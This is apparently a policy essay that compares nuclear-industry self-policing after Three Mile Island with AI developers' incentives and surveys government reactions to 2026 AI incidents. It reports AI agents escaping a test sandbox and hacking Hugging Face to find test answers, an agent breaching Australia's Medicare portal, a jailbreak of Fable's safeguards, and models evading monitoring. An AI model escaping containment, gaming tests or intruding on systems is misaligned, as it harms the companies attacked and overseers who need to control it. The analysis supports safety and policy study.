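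The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). Four days later the company announced that he would retire early. In *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (1988), an NRC official, Linville, wrote that the change was a response to INPO's letter. In March the company announced that its chairman and chief executive, James Everett, would retire the following month, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988), which gave no reason.

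Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Rees for the claim that INPO orchestrated the firing of both men by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letters describe a more open process, in which INPO asked the company itself to give the criticism to the NRC, and both men formally retired. But Pate had made sure the board could not keep the matter between itself and its managers.

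INPO had warned those managers for more than two years before the shutdown, but little had changed, and its inspectors had even thought the plant was improving. The pressure worked only after the NRC had closed both reactors. The shutdown also hurt the plant's other owners, and two of them, Atlantic City Electric and Delmarva Power & Light, sued Philadelphia Electric. This episode is good evidence that peers can add to a regulator's power, but much weaker evidence that they can replace it.

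### The lawsuit that other reactor owners wanted to end

A shared stake can also give companies a reason to hide one another's failures. General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, sued the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion and settled in January 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reported that the manufacturer would give the utility up to $37 million in rebates over ten years, less than 1 per cent of the claim. Trout, relying on a February 1983 newspaper article, says other reactor owners had pressed for the settlement. The trial was revealing damaging information about how the utility ran its plant and how the manufacturer controlled quality.

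The small sum is consistent with that explanation, but also with a weak case. The settlement kept the public from hearing further witnesses, but it did not erase the testimony already given. NRC staff reviewed the trial record to see whether it changed their understanding of the accident, and finished their *Report of the Review of the Babcock and Wilcox–General Public Utilities Lawsuit* (1983) on the accident's fourth anniversary.

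Companies that fear a backlash may gain more from silence than from safety. In the earlier example of two developers, a precaution was worth 6 to each. Suppose the disaster has now happened, and hiding the worst details would halve each developer's loss from the backlash, from 300 to 150. Silence is then worth 150 to each, more than the precaution was, because the backlash is no longer a small probability. It may also take only a few telephone calls. Discovery would make the backlash worse, but frightened companies may take that risk.

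INPO has some protection against this temptation. Ellis told the oil spill commission that INPO cannot legally act as an advocate for nuclear power, which keeps the inspectors apart from the lobbyists. INPO keeps its ratings confidential. Operators probably speak more freely to its inspectors as a result, but the people living near Peach Bottom did not learn from INPO that the plant had received the lowest rating INPO gives.

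### Why the utilities waited until 1979

The 1975 change to the nuclear liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, made the utilities share the cost of one another's accidents but did not lead them to police one another. Trout attributes this to the law collecting money only after an accident, whereas a mutual charges its members in advance. The small size of the contributions probably mattered too. The law capped them at $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was little compared with the price of a reactor, and the claims from Three Mile Island never grew large enough to trigger them. The new safety rules cost the utilities far more. The Nation cites a 1995 study in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* which found that over 90 per cent of the profits investors could have expected from existing plants disappeared after the accident. A utility could reasonably worry little about the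 liability law and still be very afraid of the NRC. The 1975 change therefore doesn't show whether a large shared stake would have led the utilities to police one another, only that a small one did not.

But the larger stake also existed before 1979. Regulation had been tightening for years, and the utilities could have guessed that a meltdown would bring more. They may have done nothing partly because they did not expect a meltdown. According to The Nation, the industry's experts considered one almost impossible and dismissed the plot of *The China Syndrome* as far-fetched. The regulation of the early 1970s had also come without a serious accident, so utilities had not learned from it to monitor one another.

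Unlike the utilities, AI developers are already aware of the danger. Several of their chief executives have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and some people in the industry talk about Three Mile Island as a precedent. If disbelief held the utilities back, this awareness should make it easier for AI developers to act in advance. It will help much less if the obstacle was that each utility preferred to leave the work to others. The nuclear record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the accident ended the disbelief and created an immediate need to satisfy the government at the same time.

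Other industries have also waited for a disaster before creating a safety body. Bob Graham, co-chair of the oil spill commission, pointed out that the nuclear and chemical industries had each created theirs after one (*BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model*, NEI Nuclear Notes, 2011). His commission was recommending a similar body for oil companies after the worst offshore spill in American history. Such lists may be misleading, since people are more likely to notice safety bodies that follow a famous accident. Still, these examples give little reason to expect AI developers to create one before a disaster.

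After the utilities had experienced one backlash, they kept working to prevent another. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to INPO in 2026, although most of the people who ran those utilities in 1979 had long since left. Institutions can evidently sustain a fear of backlash, even if they might not have created it.

Newcomers to nuclear power have been less willing to take part. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal programme to build advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, warned of "the risk to the entire industry" if companies did not work together. Some of the start-ups replied that it was too early to commit, or that INPO had designed its methods for larger reactors. These objections are reasonable, and many of the companies have yet to build anything. But the start-ups share the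 industry's reputation as fully as the old utilities do, and this has not persuaded them to join.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

The chemical industry tried a more lenient system. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and other chemical companies feared for their own reputations. In 1988 their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. But they reported on their own progress, and in the early years the association did not require outside inspections or expel members that fell short.

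Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the government every year. King and Lenox took the reports for 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production. They then looked at whether companies in the programme improved faster than other chemical companies.

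The members improved more slowly, and they had already tended to be dirtier for their size and line of business. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the programme's reputation and leave the effort to others. The study found no sign that the programme had made its members cleaner, though it cannot fully rule out that they would have done even worse on their own, because companies chose whether to join.

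Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that it reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. That fits better with the view of the oil spill commission, which, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, listed chemicals among the industries that had transformed their safety through peer organisations.

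The difference may arise because an explosion hurts the company that has it, whereas steady pollution mostly hurts the neighbours. A company that learns how to prevent explosions has reason to do so even without sanctions, but its promise to take a precaution is less reliable when the precaution mainly benefits others. Much of the work on catastrophic AI risk falls between these cases. A disaster would ruin the developer responsible, but it is unlikely in any one year, and the developer would bear only a small part of the harm.

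### Whether AI developers could copy the utilities

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article for Live Science, Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential, but asks whether the companies can act by themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. Bhardwaj offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint, and warns that incidents like the one in which an AI hacked an Australian government healthcare website could lead to something much worse, such as an electricity grid being shut down.

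Bhardwaj uses the word "hostages" partly in a new sense, arguing that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without safeguards, others may take that as permission to do the same. No utility was driven to run its reactor carelessly because a rival in another state was winning customers that way. INPO solved the problem of a shared reputation among companies that were not racing each other, while AI developers would have to deal with both the shared reputation and the race.

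Most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, and state regulators let them recover reasonable costs from their customers. An engineer in Ohio could tell a colleague in Florida how to stop a valve from sticking, and the Ohio utility would lose no business. An AI developer that held back a model for a month to satisfy an inspector might lose customers to one that did not. But competition need not destroy a policing system, since many utilities had to compete to sell power from the 1990s onwards and still stayed in INPO. The difficulty is more likely to be setting one up when companies already compete hard.

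AI has the advantage of fewer companies to organise. The Future of Life Institute graded only nine leading developers in July 2026, whereas INPO had to bring together dozens of utilities. But nobody could open a reactor without a licence from the NRC, and AI has no equivalent requirement. Scott (2026) reports in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that by August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter calling for wider use of models that anyone can download and modify. Most signatories do not build frontier models, but they have an interest in preventing a club of large developers from deciding who may release what. Such a club would also struggle to enforce its rules on developers in China.

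AI developers would be less willing than nuclear utilities to accept inspectors on loan from other companies. Utilities bought their reactors from the same few manufacturers, so a visitor from a neighbouring plant could learn little that was commercially valuable, whereas a visitor from a rival AI developer might learn how the company trains its best model. Some of the evidence about AI safety is proprietary, because an inspector investigating why a model deceives its users may need to see how the company trained it. The motto that the oil spill commission addressed to oil companies with similar worries, and placed at the head of its chapter on the industry, *Safety is not proprietary*, therefore does not fully apply to AI. Permanent staff who work for no developer could reduce this problem. So might the outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire in September 2026, but a rival that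 never sees the auditors' findings cannot use them to exert pressure.

The utilities could also agree on what to count, such as automatic reactor shutdowns and the radiation doses recorded by workers' badges. AI developers have no accepted equivalent for the risk of catastrophe. Each writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds, so a chief executive with a poor rating could dispute the scale. INPO had to develop its scale too, and it raised Peach Bottom's rating shortly before the scandal. Developers could start with rough measures, such as how often a model evades its monitoring or how long the company takes to report an incident. A developer would be tempted to improve its figures by looking less hard for problems, so someone else would have to check them.

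Insurance could give the ratings some force, but AI developers have no equivalent of NEIL. Trout found in late 2025 that start-ups such as Armilla and established insurers such as Munich Re were selling AI cover, but only for small and medium accidents involving AI products. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, and some of the feared disasters would cost far more. The nuclear industry's history is also a reason not to expect too much of insurance, since private insurers already covered the utilities' liability to the public before Three Mile Island. Trout takes this as evidence that mutuals are better than ordinary insurers at making companies watch one another. It might equally mean that neither kind achieves much until an accident has frightened the customers.

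Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle for companies that compete. Developers can probably exchange warnings about dangerous faults and agree to outside inspections without much legal risk. An agreement to delay new models, or to shut a careless rival out of the market, looks much more like a cartel. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, suspects that a cartel is what the American giants want. In Doctorow's view, they would love to stop competing and be protected from China, and a declared emergency over superintelligence would give the government grounds to excuse them from antitrust law. Even developers with better motives would face that suspicion, and the penalties that would best discipline a rival are also the most likely to bring a lawsuit.

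Finally, INPO could take its complaints to a regulator with the power to close a plant. Trout reports Rees and Neil Gunningham's argument that self-regulation in the nuclear industry lasts only while companies believe the government might otherwise do more. The history since the 1990s is some evidence against this. The Nation describes how Congress pressed the NRC to go easier on the industry and how the NRC's fines fell sharply, yet INPO survived. But the NRC could still shut a reactor, and a utility could not be sure that it would never do so again.

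AI developers in the United States face no comparable power. President Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" when he announced the voluntary White House commitment in September 2026. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, replied that the commitment lacked effective enforcement and asked who would police the companies. If an AI version of INPO found a developer as badly run as Peach Bottom, it could write the same kind of letter to the developer's board and send copies to the press, customers and other developers. But no American official who received a copy could order the company to stop.

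AI developers share at most one of the conditions that helped the utilities, a small number of leading companies. They could develop common measures and hire independent inspectors themselves, at some expense. The government would have to provide clear permission under antitrust law and a regulator able to punish, and probably catastrophe insurance too. Bhardwaj's blueprint therefore calls for the companies to build voluntarily, before any disaster, what the utilities built after one and with the NRC's backing.

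AI developers could most easily copy the utilities' exchange of warnings, which requires no inspections or penalties. A clear warning about the fault at Davis-Besse would have helped the operators of Three Mile Island. Developers could warn one another about failures in training or monitoring, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. But a warning is useful only to a company that acts on it. By 1986 the utilities had a system for learning from one another's mistakes, yet Philadelphia Electric still had not taught its operators about the control-rod errors at other plants.

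## What governments did after AI developers' failures

By December 2026 no AI accident had come close to Three Mile Island, but governments had responded to several smaller failures and scares. Their fastest binding measures each covered one company's products and ended within about three weeks. After teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, California and New York adopted lasting but narrow rules for a whole class of products. The American proposals to restrict every frontier developer had not become law.

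### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that offers companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or romantic partners. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide at length with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both families sued the companies over the deaths.

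In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots for harm to children. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram and its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders did not restrict what the companies could sell. Most of the seven had no connection with either death, although Meta had its own scandal that summer over internal guidelines that let its chatbots flirt with children.

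In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Operators must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, remind children to take breaks, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law applies to every operator in the state, whatever its record. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, before Adam Raine died, so his death may have helped it pass but did not prompt it. Setzer's death probably mattered more, since his mother campaigned for the law. New York adopted similar rules in May 2025, three months before the Raine family sued.

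These laws are the best example so far of harm linked to one or two companies' products leading to binding rules for many. But a careful company can comply cheaply, and the laws don't limit how developers train more powerful models. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might end up banning children from using these products entirely. A developer would not pay much to inspect its rivals just to avoid duties as light as the ones he signed into law.

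### Sexual images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would alter photographs of real women and children to make them sexual. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January. Malaysia restored access after 12 days and Indonesia after 22, once the company had promised better safeguards. Neither country blocked other companies' image generators. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations into X or xAI, not into the industry.

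Britain also turned to rules that apply to everyone, though the scandal only sped up measures that were already under way. Ministers said they would bring into force a new offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, and would outlaw tools designed for the purpose. Parliament had created the offence in 2025, and the government had announced its plan to ban the tools in December, before the scandal broke.

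Officials could easily single out xAI because other leading chatbots generally refused such requests. Similarly, when California suspended Cruise's permits, rivals such as Waymo kept theirs. xAI's rivals had no more reason than Waymo did to expect to be restricted.

### The alarm over Mythos

The event that changed American policy most in 2026 was an announcement by Anthropic, not an accident. On 7 April the company said it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave selected companies access so that they could find and repair the flaws in their own systems first.

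Within hours, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of financial firms to warn them. Officials in Canada, India and Japan soon held similar meetings. The officials asked possible victims to strengthen their defences but placed no limits on developers. Some security researchers thought that Anthropic had exaggerated, and in one test, small, freely available models also identified one of the best-known flaws.

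The Trump administration came into office opposed to AI regulation and revoked President Biden's order on sharing safety information. Its approach changed markedly after Mythos appeared, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, the new frontier models prompted the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June.

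The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to strengthen government networks and develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

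The order has no expiry date and binds federal agencies but not developers. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or permit system. Trump had postponed signing for two weeks over concerns that the order might stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

The order partly fits the theory of a shared stake, since one developer's model led to a policy for all of them. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos as a precaution, so pressure on careless rivals would not have prevented the response. To avoid it, a developer would have had to stop its rivals from building more capable models, which is much harder than persuading them to run their tests properly. The alarm was also mainly among officials and bankers, whereas people usually describe a regulatory backlash as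 beginning with public anger.

States were already making other rules for frontier developers. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that states including California and New York were passing laws on frontier models, and California's SB 53 dates from 2025. But Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on 4 June that a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives had proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed it, developers would have less reason to fear a backlash from state legislatures.

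### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, but this order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

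The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. According to Kahn and Forlini, Amazon had found a way past Fable's protections against hacking. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

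Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details of its evidence. But if Anthropic was right that every developer's safeguards had the same kind of weakness, the government acted against only one of the developers that shared it. That would be evidence against the idea that restrictions spread whenever developers share a fault. While the order lasted, Anthropic's rivals faced one fewer strong competitor.

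Politics may explain part of this. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, during the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also mentions a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A company on better terms with the White House might have settled the matter privately.

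In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. By then Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards. It also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

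Those promises may matter more than the order itself. Anthropic hoped the common scale for measuring jailbreaks would become the basis of industry-wide rules. If that happened, a dispute over one company's model would eventually have affected every developer. But the promises were voluntary, and a shared scale is a modest burden.

The episode also shows that American officials have at least one way to force a frontier model off the market, even though no agency licenses such models. The Commerce Department did so in an afternoon, but its powers concern exports and national security, and it would struggle to use them against a model that was dangerous only within the United States.

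### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models. On 26 June the company announced that it would at first release the GPT-5.6 series only to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest of the three models, remained below the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but did not want such a process to become the long-term default. It released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

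The request had no legal force, and the executive order signed that month disclaimed any power to require a licence. But the government had just made Anthropic switch off two models, so refusing would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the measures against the two companies as "improvised regulation". The government denied that it was in effect running a licensing system.

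This was the closest a federal restriction came to spreading from one developer to another in 2026, but the dispute over Fable may not have caused it. OpenAI linked the limited release to its work on the framework in the June order, which grew out of the alarm over Mythos. Sol was also the company's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. Officials might have made the same request even if nobody had found a jailbreak in Fable. The delay lasted 13 days, and OpenAI's chosen partners could use the models throughout.

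### The break-in at Hugging Face

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of two OpenAI models involved in the July incident that CNAS called a warning shot. During a test, AI agents running on these models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, there were over 1,000 agents and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

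Kahn and Forlini wrote that some security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and they asked whether this accident was it. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told them that most existing AI regulation does not cover models that developers use inside their own companies. A government review before release would therefore miss an accident like this one.

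Officials are not known to have ordered OpenAI to withdraw either model. An actual attack on another company seems to have brought a milder response than a disputed weakness in Fable's safeguards did in June. One possible reason is that the attack was already over, whereas officials feared that foreign hackers would use Fable. OpenAI's better relations with the administration may also have helped.

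Some members of Congress wanted stronger rules. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, quickly called for mandatory independent testing and for companies to disclose security incidents. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add provisions on containing AI systems to an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). His proposal is the most direct response to the incident.

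The attack also gave people an argument against some restrictions. Hugging Face had investigated it with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because American models refused requests that looked too much like hacking. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that the United States should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. A law that banned models with hacking skills might have left Hugging Face less able to defend itself.

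### The kill-switch bill

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cited the Hugging Face attack, the government's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic, and an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down.

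The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the two companies learned of the attack. The attack therefore helped the sponsors promote the bill but did not lead them to write it. The export controls on Anthropic came early enough to have influenced the sponsors.

The bill would require large developers to be able to cut off users, stop a model or shut it down completely, and to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. These requirements would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The secretary of homeland security could also order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

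The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. A regulator could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill also appears to leave out models that a company has not yet offered to customers, the gap Wallich described.

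The bill might even give developers less to fear from one another's failures. An emergency order would apply only to the company whose system caused the incident, so a government with that power would have less need to restrict every developer in a crisis. The duties for all large developers are fairly light, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually switch it off already.

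### The proposed ban

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar proposed a much harsher bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. An individual who broke the law could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and a company would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the government dissolves it.

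The ban is broader than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A strict regulator might apply that definition to models already on sale. If Congress passed the bill, careful and careless developers alike would have to stop, and every company would suffer the kind of loss that the shared-stake argument predicts.

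Sanders and Casar cited OpenAI's July incident and said that Anthropic and Meta had also recently acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also quoted earlier promises by all three companies to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous. Supporters of the ban see the failures as the whole industry's fault, which makes it harder for any developer to argue that only its rival should be punished.

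Sanders was already campaigning for a halt before the July attack. In March he had drafted the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The attack gave him a vivid example and may have persuaded him to go further.

Sanders' proposed ban was unlikely to pass soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its support in Congress was unclear, but described the proposal as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the proposal a "profound mistake" because China would continue without the United States, according to TheWrap.

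### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government was planning stricter rules for AI.

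The breach may well have changed Australian policy. In December 2025 the government had set aside a proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and decided to rely mainly on existing laws. The new rules, which were still only planned, would reverse that decision and would probably affect companies that had nothing to do with the breach. Australia is a small part of the market for American developers, so even strict rules there would cost them far less than similar rules at home.

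The three months of silence are a separate reason for governments to act, because they can't respond to an accident they don't know about, and other developers can't learn from it. A law requiring prompt reporting would also cover careful companies, but they might welcome it if the reports revealed dangerous faults in their own systems.

### Congress before and after the midterm elections

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported. But members of Congress could not agree on what to pass, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump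 as still opposed to regulation. The White House instead announced the voluntary commitment that six companies signed at the end of the month.

Democrats did well in the November midterms, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. By early December neither the kill-switch bill nor the ban had become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause.

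Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, noted that members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but that any law would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. Londono, who favours light regulation, hoped this would lead to a compromise. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the elections could bring a national standard and tougher oversight, but that many differences between state laws would remain.

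If Congress passes a law in 2027, it will be difficult to say which event caused it. Voters were also worried about jobs, electricity bills and data centres, and the developers' chief executives were asking for regulation. An accident may matter most when it helps pass a bill that people already wanted for other reasons, as seems to have happened with California's law on companion chatbots.

### The responses compared

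The table separates measures that took effect from proposals, and shows how closely each was connected with the event.

| Event | Response | Binding on companies? | Who was covered | How long | Connection with the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' suicides, 2024 and 2025 | California and New York rules on companion chatbots | Yes | All operators in each state | No end date | Setzer's death helped; California's bill preceded Raine's |
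| The same | Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Companies had to answer questions | Seven companies | No restriction on products | Strong |
| Grok's sexual images, January 2026 | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | Yes | Grok | 22 and 12 days | Direct |
| The same | British offence and planned ban on tools | The offence is; the ban was a plan | Anyone who makes such images or tools | No end date | Already under way |
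| Mythos, April 2026 | June executive order | No | Developers that volunteer | No end date | Strong, but there was no accident |
| Fable jailbreak, June 2026 | Export controls | Yes | Two Anthropic models | 18 days | Direct |
| GPT-5.6's hacking ability, June 2026 | Request for a limited release | No | Three OpenAI models | 13 days | No accident |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Not law | Largest developers | Proposal | Drafted before the disclosure |
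| The same | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | All developers | Proposal | Cited as a reason; Sanders already wanted a halt |
| Medicare breach, June 2026 | Stricter Australian rules | Not law | Not yet fixed | Plan | Probably strong |

### Whether anything resembles a halt

None of these measures stopped companies from developing more powerful models. The strongest American measure against an AI developer took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days, but the company could still train their successors. It released improved versions of both in September and again in November. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, but xAI could keep developing it. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the NRC issued no operating licences to anyone for most of a year.

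Three Mile Island was much more frightening than anything that happened in AI in 2026, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal killed nobody, and most people would not have noticed them without the news reports. Governments' mild response to these incidents is therefore poor evidence of how they would respond to a large accident, though it is good evidence of how they respond to small ones.

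The lasting rules for a whole class of companies came after the deaths of children whose names and faces the public knew. The attack on Hugging Face was technically more alarming, but its victim was a company. With so few cases, this pattern may be a coincidence. Rules on chatbots for children are also much easier to write than rules on frontier models. Still, the pattern fits what happened with nuclear power, where the amount of physical harm did not determine how strongly the public reacted.

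Legislation also takes time. About 20 months passed between Setzer's death and the signing of SB 243, a short law in a state that was willing to regulate. If Congress took as long to respond to the Hugging Face attack, a federal law would arrive in early 2028. The lack of one by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether the attack will eventually lead to restrictions. Developers did, however, avoid the immediate, industry-wide tightening that the NRC imposed on utilities in 1979.

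## What developers have done to press one another

Although governments responded mildly to the accidents of 2026, developers could still fear a backlash enough to press their rivals. An act by one developer is good evidence of this if it meets three conditions:

- It aims to make another developer work more safely.
- It costs the developer that does it something, such as money, customers or goodwill.
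- The developer says that it acted from fear of restrictions, or that fear explains the act better than other motives do.

Developers' motives are hard to tell apart, but they should lead to different behaviour. A developer that fears a backlash should worry most about failures that the public would notice and blame on the industry, even if they do little damage. A developer that worries about the harm itself should press hardest on the deadliest risks, including ones that few people have heard of. Commercial rivalry should lead developers to attack their strongest competitors. A company about to sell shares to the public should want to show that its own models are safe, which it can do without making other companies' models safer.

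### Criticism of xAI

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, dangers and safety tests. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Shortly before the release, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

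Safety researchers at two rival companies objected on social media. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", complaining that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods and that its companion mode encouraged emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's failure to publish a safety report "reckless", according to Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Marks admitted that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own reports, but said they at least tested their models and wrote down the results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous abilities but did not give the results.

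Barak and Marks clearly wanted a rival to change its safety practice, but a social media post takes little effort. Barak wrote that he had hesitated because he worked for a competitor, and that "it's not about competition". In the published excerpts from their posts, neither man mentions restrictions on the industry. Both were concerned about a public scandal, but also about dangers that few people outside the field would have noticed, so worry about harm explains their posts at least as well as fear of a backlash. They also wrote as individuals, and their employers do not seem to have taken the matter further.

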